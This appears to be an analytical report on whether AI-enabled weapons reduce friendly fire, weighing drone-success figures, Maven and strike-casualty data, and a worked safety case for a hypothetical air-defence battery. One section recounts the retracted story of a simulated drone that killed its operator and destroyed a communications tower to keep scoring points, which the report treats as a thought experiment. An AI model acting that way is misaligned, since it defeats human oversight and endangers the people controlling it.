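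Self-destruction adds only limited protection against a mistaken attack. It enforces the time limit by ending the search of a weapon that has found nothing. It also deals with malfunctioning weapons that are still in the air, which can close an area to their own side, much as a minefield does, even if they never attack. Scharre credits this point to John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. But a timer set for 30 minutes will not protect a friendly vehicle that the weapon finds after ten, and identical weapons could share a faulty timer.

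The reply therefore succeeds against the most extreme version of Scharre's argument, because single-use weapons with short flights, sent to places without friendly troops, cannot cause mass friendly fire, however bad their software. It is much less convincing for reusable drones, or for large numbers of weapons launched near a moving front, where the damage depends mainly on how quickly the people launching the next weapons learn of the first mistake. If the weapons have no communications link, those people will probably have to learn of it from the friendly unit under attack.

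## Does the evidence support claims that AI reduces friendly fire?

Developers and officials say that AI can make weapons safer for the people around them, and it could plausibly prevent some friendly fire. Showing that it does would require comparing how often forces attack their own side with and without the software, in similar conditions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a machine-learning weapon or decision-support system. The claims are based on other measures, such as how many drones reach their targets. Critics of AI have often relied on equally indirect evidence.

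### The case for AI

The best argument for AI is that fatigue and stress cause people to make mistakes but don't affect software. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes how tired analysts overlook small objects in drone footage. Software applies the same calculation to every frame. The US Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

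But tiredness and panic explain only some friendly fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mainly lacked information, so software that combines more data might have helped them more than software that never tires. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report by the research organisation CNA, describes a pilot who matched information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked it, causing casualties among the civilians and friendly forces there. A program that compared the aim point with the reported positions of the threat and of friendly units could have raised an alarm. CNA drew on a review of thousands of incidents. The review is good evidence of how people make mistakes, but it was not a trial of software to prevent them.

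According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-term plan is to build a shared picture of friendly and enemy movements that every autonomous system can use. If it worked, it would address the most common cause of friendly fire in RAND's mock battles, which was not knowing where a neighbouring unit was.

Software could also block a weapon from firing when a friendly unit has reported a position near the target. This may be the most useful safeguard, and it needs no machine learning, because a fixed rule can compare two sets of coordinates. Its benefit depends on which units report. Suppose an army has 100 vehicles near the front and 90 of them report their positions. Without the safeguard, crews would mistakenly attack 1% of the reporting vehicles, which already appear on their maps, and 10% of the others, for a total of 1.9 attacks. A perfect block on attacks near reported positions would prevent 0.9 of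 those attacks, which is less than half, even though it would cover 90% of the vehicles. Machine learning might protect the remaining vehicles by recognising them in images, but it can misidentify them with high confidence.

Developers' public statements tend to be less specific. In November 2026, journalists asked Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, about Maven and civilian deaths. A spokesperson replied that the company's "superior technology is critical" to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The quoted reply contains no error rate for civilians or friendly troops.

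Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has argued that a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank, and that a more intelligent weapon could. He is right about the mine, which cannot recognise a friendly truck either. But a landmine is a very low standard for comparison, and the argument doesn't establish how often the more intelligent weapon would be wrong.

People who have run such programmes can be more guarded. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned of "a risk of becoming overly reliant on machine outputs" in an interview for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a similar division between people who see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties and people who say it cannot replace professional judgement.

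### From 10–20% to 70–80%

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on combat data and put them on drones, which raised the drones' odds of hitting Russian targets "three- or four-fold". That increase does not necessarily mean the software had become much better at recognising Russians.

The figure comes from the CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. With autonomous navigation, software steers the drone, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link or the operator is unskilled. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that the industry had largely concentrated on the final stretch of the flight.

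The percentages don't quite match the multiple, since a rise from 20% to 70% is 3.5-fold but a rise from 10% to 80% is eightfold. The standard for success is also loose. Bondar noted that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. That may be good enough against an isolated truck but is less reassuring when friendly troops are a street away.

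Even if the figure is exactly right, we can learn nothing about friendly fire from it, because it measures what happens after somebody has chosen a target. Bondar reported that people still made the decisions to attack. If an operator mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Suppose operators launch 1,000 drones and choose a friendly vehicle by mistake in 1% of cases.

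| Drones launched | Success rate | Enemy vehicles hit | Friendly vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 148.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 742.5 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 75% | 148.5 | 1.5 |

If the army launches the same number of drones, it hits five times as many friendly vehicles. If it instead launches fewer drones and hits the same number of enemy vehicles, its friendly losses stay the same. In both cases it hits one friendly vehicle for every 99 enemy ones, because the guidance does not affect which vehicles the operator chooses.

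Guidance could still affect friendly fire indirectly, in ways the success rate does not measure. A drone that stays under control is less likely to come down on its own side's trench. But Bondar counted it as an advantage that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That lets people with much less practice at telling vehicles apart choose the targets.

### Other ways to flatter a system

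Advocates can also cite results from the most favourable conditions. One of the CSIS study's key findings first gives the lock-on range of target-recognition software as up to 2 km, then adds that this is in optimal conditions and that the average in combat is 1 km. According to the same finding, the software also counters camouflage, but the study later lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the problems that have slowed deployment. Maven's accuracy also fell sharply in bad weather.

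The apparent benefit of the software also depends on what it is compared with. The old success rate of 10 to 20% is for drones that need constant manual control and a stable link. An army that wants more hits could also use fibre-optic drones, which the enemy cannot jam and which the operator controls until impact. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he expected them to become more common. For friendly fire, the fair comparison is with an operator who has a good map of friendly positions and time to consult it. If the software outperforms only operators who have neither, the army might prevent more friendly fire by supplying the map.

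A demonstration can also be mistaken for a test. The 2020 video in which an algorithm marked a tree and a pedestrian as identical targets was a company executive's presentation. In a test, evaluators would have chosen the scenes in advance and counted every such error.

Success in combat can also mislead. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions using dozens of ground robots and small drones, without infantry. Some called it a "seminal moment", but CSIS noted that people were steering the machines remotely. The attack was a real achievement, but it provided almost no evidence about autonomous weapons because of this remote control.

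Some developers report error rates, but for errors other than mistaking friendly forces for hostile ones. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that uses machine learning to recognise aircraft and missiles by their sound, has a false-positive rate of 1.6%, according to CSIS. It isn't clear whether 1.6% of its alerts are false or whether 1.6% of harmless sounds set it off. Either way, the figure measures false alarms caused by cars, birds and people. A friendly helicopter sounds the same as an enemy helicopter of the same model, so a system with few false alarms of this kind could still often mistake friendly aircraft for hostile ones.

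The Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence does better by testing its models on images that do not overlap with the training data, including images of tanks in unusual colours, under camouflage or behind anti-drone nets. But CSIS's example is a Russian tank, and testing for friendly fire would require as much effort on Ukrainian vehicles.

Failures can also go uncounted. On the night of the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and his friends were going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and Barakat lost an arm.

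The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven succeeded if measured only by detections, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software made that judgement, but a count of detections would not reveal the mistake, whoever made it.

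The Pentagon also cannot easily reconstruct such a count. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Without a record of which attacks used AI, officials cannot calculate an error rate for those attacks or show that it is lower than the rate for others.

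### Failed trials and the companies' replies

News reports describe some failures that company presentations leave out. Anduril sells Lattice, software that it says lets a few people direct many uncrewed machines. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Lattice had failed during a US Navy exercise off California that May. It also reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones after crashes and missed targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of weapons development and that it tests aggressively to find them early.

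The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that attack drones from the German company Stark missed their targets in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark defended crashes as part of how it tests and improves its drones.

These replies are reasonable, since a company that never reports a failure is probably running easy tests or not reporting the hard ones. But if a failed trial reveals little because the product is still changing, the companies can't claim much from one good demonstration either.

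Bohdan's experience is harder to dismiss as a development problem because his unit is at war. The unit tried AI targeting systems, which he described to Euromaidan Press as "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. This is only one unit's experience, and neither he nor the outlet gave a success rate, but it suggests that the CSIS study's figure of 70 to 80% may not hold for every system or kind of target.

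These failures are much better evidence of unreliable equipment than of unreliable recognition software. Critics should not treat them as evidence of friendly fire, because a boat that stops or a drone that misses has not mistaken a friend for an enemy. The failures do put nearby troops and sailors at risk of accidents, but such accidents count as friendly fire only under the broadest definitions.

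### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI developer Anthropic has argued publicly that its own products are not good enough for autonomous weapons. Albergotti reported that the Maven Smart System uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused in a public statement to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons.

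Amodei argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to run such weapons, and that supplying the models for this purpose would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He did not object to the weapons in principle, and accepted that they might become important for national defence. But he said that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also said that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

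Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

Amodei argued that the models make too many mistakes, but the Pentagon's reply was mostly about who has the right to decide. Parnell's statement did not dispute Amodei's claim, though Amodei did not publish an error rate to support it.

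His statement still deserves some weight. Anthropic knows its models well and risked losing government business by refusing, though it also stood to gain, since a reputation for caution appeals to some customers and employees. The claim is plausible for large language models, which Albergotti also described as far from able to make targeting decisions. It is much weaker evidence about the small vision models on Ukrainian drones, which developers train for narrow tasks and which fail in different ways. A drone's recognition model might be better or worse than Claude at telling a friendly tank from an enemy one, and only a test of that model could show which.

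### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Airwars has tried to examine Maven's effects using data on real casualties. In Shabibi's investigation, published on 18 November 2026, Airwars compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. According to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived that month at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Airwars has tracked such strikes since 2007, and Bot Mutiny summarised its figures, which are used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

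| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets faster. If it made some of the additional strikes possible, it contributed to the deaths they caused, even if it identified every target correctly.

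The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The proportions in the last row correspond to about 9 strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. A difference that size could easily arise by chance.

Other changes make it even harder to isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each, even without AI. Airwars had no similar area without Maven to use as a comparison.

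The Intercept, which co-published the investigation, acknowledged that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions without information about which strikes used AI. Its headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but suggests that AI caused the rise. The more modest claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm fits the data much better. Palantir made its statement about protecting civilians in reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, and the article included no response from the Pentagon.

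None of this measures friendly fire. A caption in Shabibi's article mentions a US strike in Somalia on 28 September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly troops, more than a year before Maven arrived. If Airwars had counted friendly deaths instead of civilian ones, that strike alone might have made the years without AI look far worse. Friendly-fire deaths are too rare for a comparison of two-year periods in one country to reveal much about them, whichever side it seems to favour.

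### The Kuwait shootdown

On 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the losses with the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

The article offered no evidence that AI was involved, and acknowledged that the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault. It treated a Patriot battery operated by Kuwait as the most likely cause, but also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report from two days earlier in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot down all three. US Central Command declined to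 comment.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service had listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. That confirms the type of incident but not its cause. If the reports about the fighter are right, a pilot fired, and no public evidence suggests that the pilot was acting on a machine-learning system's output. If a Patriot had been responsible, the incident would have been another failure involving older automation. The New Lines article raised useful questions about why IFF had not protected the jets, but they would be just as relevant without machine learning.

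### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities have reported from 155 to more than 175 deaths, mostly students and teachers, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not released a final public conclusion.

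Many people suspected that AI was at fault. *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, attributed more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to "an AI-enabled target recognition error". The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Readers who see only the organisation's name could easily mistake it for an OECD finding.

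The available reporting suggests that human error led to the strike on the school. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which had probably been on a US target list that analysts had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school, but human analysts missed these signs or did not update the database. Lawfare likewise blamed a "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets, rather than AI.

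Maven could still have played some part, since Foreign Policy in Focus reported that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. But a system can help plan a strike without choosing or misidentifying the target, so critics who blame Maven's recognition software need evidence that the software misidentified this one. Albergotti's account is not conclusive either, because his sources are mostly anonymous, but it explains the known facts better than a recognition error does.

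Some defenders of AI then drew too strong a conclusion from the same case. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information. He may be right, but nobody had tested it on the Minab files, and he also noted that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. The comparison shows that a careful check would have worked better than a careless one, whether a person or a program did it. Computer-vision software for detecting changes between satellite images was also available, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

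In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the newsletter writer benvanroo compared Minab with a crash in which a human driver hits a self-driving car and the headlines blame the car. Albergotti made a similar comparison to driving. The analogy is fair as a complaint about premature blame, but it is not evidence that AI weapons are safer. Researchers can compare cars by crashes per mile, but armies do not publish how often their weapons encounter friendly troops or civilians, so outsiders cannot calculate an equivalent rate.

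### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He said the software earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the developers penalised it for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

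News organisations around the world repeated the story as the result of a simulation. Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The idea behind the story is sound, because a learning system can earn a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Hamilton said the outcome was plausible. But a thought experiment cannot show how likely the outcome is, and it should not be counted as an observed failure. Even a real simulation with that result would have been weak evidence about mistaken identity, because the imagined drone attacked its operator without mistaking anyone for an enemy.

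## What would a developer have to show before a weapon is fielded?

Since nobody has published how often AI-enabled weapons attack their own side, a developer who wants to field one has to argue from design and tests. This usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. "The model is 99% accurate" is at most one piece of that evidence, because it doesn't cover what happens in the other 1% of cases.

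This example covers one hazard, an attack on a friendly unit. The weapon is an imaginary air-defence battery guarding an air base, and its numbers are invented. A machine-learning model labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown. If the label is "hostile", the battery sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a valid reply blocks the launch. If no valid reply comes, an operator looks at the track and decides whether to approve the launch. The battery therefore attacks a friendly aircraft only if the model, IFF and the operator all fail.

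Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects armed forces to add AI to existing systems rather than field it on its own. If so, the safety case has to cover the whole battery, including its radios, displays and crew.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope states the conditions in which the developer claims the battery is safe. Here it might cover one air base, drones and cruise missiles as targets, twelve listed types of friendly aircraft (two of them flown by allies), no more than 50 tracks at once, a working IFF and data link, and crews who have passed a set course. The developer must produce evidence for each condition. If nobody tested the model on the allies' helicopters, those helicopters don't belong on the list, and the battery isn't ready for a base that they use.

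The developer also needs a rule for what happens when conditions fall outside the envelope. When a thirteenth type of aircraft arrives or the data link drops, the battery might stop using the model's labels and return to manual identification. This works only if the crew or the system detects the change. A crew can see that it is snowing, but not that IFF replies are reaching the screen 30 seconds late, so an automatic monitor has to check for that delay.

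A developer can make the argument easier by drawing the envelope narrowly, but an army at war may use the weapon outside it within days. The Patriot batteries of 2003 fought in conditions that did not suit their design. The envelope should therefore cover how the army plans to use the weapon, even where that makes testing harder.

It also specifies what to count. In this example, an encounter is one pass by a friendly aircraft through the battery's range, and the army expects 10,000 encounters in a campaign.

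### Finding the ways it could happen

Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Engineers miss these accidents when they look for hazards in the traditional way, by asking which parts could break. INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Because nobody had written a requirement to ignore these signals, the software took them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

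System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how such accidents could happen. Its main practical guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out why a controller might give them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that a controller, which may be a person or a program, chooses commands based on its beliefs about the thing it controls, and that feedback shapes those beliefs. False feedback can therefore lead a controller that is working properly to give a dangerous command.

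*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be hazardous, all of which could occur at the battery.

| Problem with the command | Example at the battery |
|---|---|
| An unsafe command is given | The operator approves a launch at a friendly jet |
| A necessary command is missing | Nobody aborts the missile after the jet's pilot calls for help |
| The timing is wrong | The battery launches before the IFF reply has had time to arrive |
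| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | A hold-fire order lapses while friendly jets are still landing |

The analysts then ask why a competent operator would approve a launch at a friendly jet. Perhaps the screen shows "no reply" both when an aircraft stays silent and when the battery's own interrogator is broken. In that case, the display must be designed to distinguish the two conditions, a requirement that no improvement to the recognition model would meet.

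System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could also have exposed the hazard behind the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F/A-18, where an order to make the launchers ready amounted to permission to fire. Each piece of equipment responded to that order as its designers intended.

The method produces causes and requirements but no probabilities, and analysts can overlook a cause. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps. Even a thorough list may be incomplete. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, concluded that nobody can fully assure such weapons' reliability, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and unexpected situations arise during operations. A developer should therefore plan to keep looking for hazards after the weapon enters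 service.

### Setting a tolerable rate

US programmes rank hazards using the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). It defines a mishap as an event causing unintentional death, injury or damage, among other harms. Friendly fire fits this definition because the crew intends to fire but not to kill its own side.

The standard ranks severity in four categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and any mishap that could kill someone is Catastrophic. It ranks probability from Frequent to Improbable, with a further level for eliminated hazards. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level. For a Catastrophic mishap, the matrix gives the following risk levels, using the example probabilities in the standard's appendix.

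| Probability level | Example range | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

The current edition is still based on the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a September 2023 amendment as the most current version. In *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), linked that amendment to the department's work on reducing civilian harm. They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that an 882F would follow only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. No 882F appears to have been published by October 2026. Safety rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026)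 issued in May for the Arnold complex, where it tests engines and aircraft, still cite 882E with Change 1.

The matrix does not specify how much friendly fire an army should tolerate. Suppose the army and the air forces that use the base will accept a 1% chance of an attack on a friendly aircraft during the campaign. Spread over 10,000 encounters, that is one attack per million.

One in a million is also the threshold for Improbable, but the number has no special authority. According to 2005 conference slides from NDIA, a defence-industry association, a committee chose the probability ranges and jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels to go down tenfold each time. The lower figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed "unapproachable". A developer should derive the tolerable rate from the number of encounters and the losses people will accept,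 as above, and write down the reasoning.

### What the safeguards are worth

The standard lists ways of reducing a risk in order of effectiveness. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by giving the battery a short-range interceptor and routing friendly aircraft above its reach. If they can't, they should change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add engineered features such as the IFF block, then warnings. Procedures and training, on which an operator's approval depends heavily, come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for a hazard that could kill.

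Now take the battery's 10,000 friendly encounters. The model wrongly labels 1 in 100 of the aircraft hostile, which makes 100. IFF fails for 1 in 50 of those, so 2 get past it. The operator misses 1 in 10 of the remaining mistakes, so the expected number of attacks is

10,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.2.

This is an average of one attack every five campaigns, which is 20 times the tolerable rate. The chance of at least one attack in a given campaign is 18%.

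The calculation also assumes that the operator spots mistakes equally well whether or not IFF has failed. If the operator instead takes a missing IFF reply as proof of an enemy, and so misses 9 mistakes in 10 when IFF fails, the expected number of attacks rises ninefold to 1.8, even though the equipment fails no more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats several safeguards. This happened in the *Gettysburg* shootdown, where hidden IFF faults both removed a check and misled the crew.

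The model can also fail in the same encounters as IFF if it has learned to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Suppose IFF fails 1 time in 50, or in 200 of the 10,000 encounters, and the model mislabels half of those 200 aircraft and no others. All 100 mislabelled aircraft would then lack an IFF reply, but a tester who measured the model and IFF separately would report the same two rates as before, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 50 for IFF.

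| What the IFF fault affects | Friends labelled hostile | Of these, IFF fails for | Operator misses | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF only | 100 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |
| IFF and the operator | 100 | 2 | 9 in 10 | 1.8 |
| IFF, the operator and the model | 100 | 100 | 9 in 10 | 90 |

Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates together assumes that they fail independently, which the developer has to show. To do this, the developer first lists everything each safeguard depends on, such as power supplies, antennas, networks, software and training, and identifies what they share. Testers then cause the shared faults on purpose. If they waited for identification friend or foe (IFF) to fail on a mislabelled aircraft, they would see about two cases per 10,000 encounters, but by switching IFF off in a simulator they can give crews dozens of cases in a week.

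The calculation also helps choose between fixes. If a clear warning that IFF is down brings the operator's miss rate back to 1 in 10, attacks fall from 1.8 to 0.2. To get the same reduction by improving only the model, the developer would have to cut its errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 900.

Even 0.2 is too many, so the developer adds a fourth safeguard, a fixed rule that blocks launches near any position a friendly aircraft has reported. If the rule stops 95% of the remaining attacks, the expected number falls to 0.01, which meets the target. But the rule depends on reports sent over the data link. If a single fault can disable both the link and IFF, the rule won't work when it is most needed, and the developer cannot claim the full 95%.

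MIL-STD-882E also ranks software in five categories by how much control it has. The highest is for software that controls something dangerous when nobody can step in to prevent a mishap, and the lowest is for software that has no effect on safety. The battery's developer would probably claim the middle category, in which the software needs someone else to complete the command and the system has redundant, independent safeguards. When the severity is Catastrophic, software in that category needs less checking than software in either of the two above it. But if one fault can disable several safeguards, the software doesn't qualify for the middle category and needs the most thorough checking, including analysis of the code.

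Reading the code of a learned model, though, reveals little. More generally, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a car-safety standard for military vehicles, notes in its abstract that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on specific ways to reduce risks.

### What AMLAS adds for the model

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, fills part of this gap. Developers start with the safety requirements for the whole system and use them to work out what the model has to achieve. For the battery, one requirement might be that the model labels no more than 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, for each type on the list and at every viewing angle in the envelope.

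The developer then has to justify the data. It should be relevant, coming from sensors and places like those in the operating envelope, and complete, covering every listed aircraft, season and angle. It should be accurate, which for friendly fire means that somebody has confirmed who each aircraft belonged to. It should also be balanced, with enough examples of rare friendly types for the model to learn them.

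Developers record which kind of model they chose, what they tried during training and why they settled on the final version. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the team picked a threshold that catches more drones but also mislabels more helicopters. The final check uses data that the developers kept out of training and tuning, preferably collected by other people.

Developers need separate evidence for deployment because a model that passed tests on recorded data may behave differently on an air-defense battery's computer with live radar. They have to show how the rest of the system handles the model's errors, monitor whether the conditions they assumed still hold, and log mistakes made in service. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers only the learned component, so following it doesn't show that the operator will catch a wrong label or that the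 abort works.

### The evidence to ask for

The full case for the battery needs at least the following.

| Evidence | What the tests should include | A result that would undermine the case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for friendly units | Every listed type, including allied ones | The model mislabels one type far more often than the rest |
| Degraded IFF and data links | Replies that are missing, late or matched to the wrong track, with and without a warning | Crews approve many more attacks on friends when the fault is hidden |
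| Tests with real crews | Ordinary crews, long watches and mistakes that are as rare as in service | Operators miss far more than 1 mistake in 10 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Aircraft types that the developers left out of training, and damaged aircraft | The model labels them hostile instead of unknown |
| A tested abort | The whole sequence, from a pilot's call for help to the missile's destruction | The sequence takes longer than the missile's flight |
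| Renewed evidence after updates | New tests whenever the model, sensors or displays change | Any safeguard gets worse, even if the model improves |

Even an average error rate for friendly units alone can hide a higher risk to one ally. Suppose an ally's helicopters make up 500 of the 10,000 encounters, and the model mislabels the aircraft in 50 of those and in 50 of the other 9,500. The average error rate is still 1 in 100, but the rate is 1 in 10 for the helicopters and 1 in 190 for the other aircraft.

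A crew test can easily make operators seem better at catching the model's errors than they would be in service. If half the tracks in an exercise carry wrong labels, the crew will soon distrust all of them. But in service, where the model mislabels 1 friendly aircraft in 100, the same crew may stop checking. The developer also has to show that operators are exercising judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement by a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, if any.

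The Arnold complex's rules limit how far a human safeguard can lower a risk rating. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1. When the main safeguard is a person, analysts may not rate the mishap's probability below Occasional, which for a Catastrophic mishap is High risk in 882E's matrix. The rules govern a test complex, but the same caution would make sense for weapons. An operator who misses 1 mistake in 10 is at the top of the complex's range for human error, and one who misses 9 in 10 is far above it.

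When the model correctly labels an unlisted aircraft "unknown", testers should also record whether the crew holds fire.

If a developer counts an abort command as a safeguard, it would have to show that people can use it before the missile reaches a friendly aircraft. Suppose the missile averages one kilometre a second, and people need 20 seconds to understand a pilot's call for help and destroy the missile. The abort can then save an aircraft 40 km away but not one at 15 km, so the safety case should count it only for targets beyond 20 km. For autonomous weapons, AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a summary of US policy, includes a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. An abort button would seem to meet that requirement on paper, even at ranges where it would be too slow to save the aircraft.

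An update can make the whole system worse even when it improves the model. Suppose a new version halves the mislabelling rate, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The crew sees fewer mistakes, comes to trust the labels more, and now misses 3 mistakes in 10 instead of 1. Expected attacks become

10,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 3/10 = 0.3,

up from 0.2. Developers can rerun tests on recorded data overnight after every update. Crew tests take longer, but they need repeating whenever an update changes what operators see or how often the labels are wrong.

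The developer also needs to base every rate in the case on enough trials, because a few error-free tests are weak evidence that errors are rare.

### The remaining risk and who accepts it

Suppose the developer has added the warning and the position block, the tests support the claimed rates, and the expected number of attacks is 0.01 per campaign. Under MIL-STD-882E, the appropriate authority must still decide whether to accept that risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever that authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so the standard's protection depends on what the authority knows and whom it answers to.

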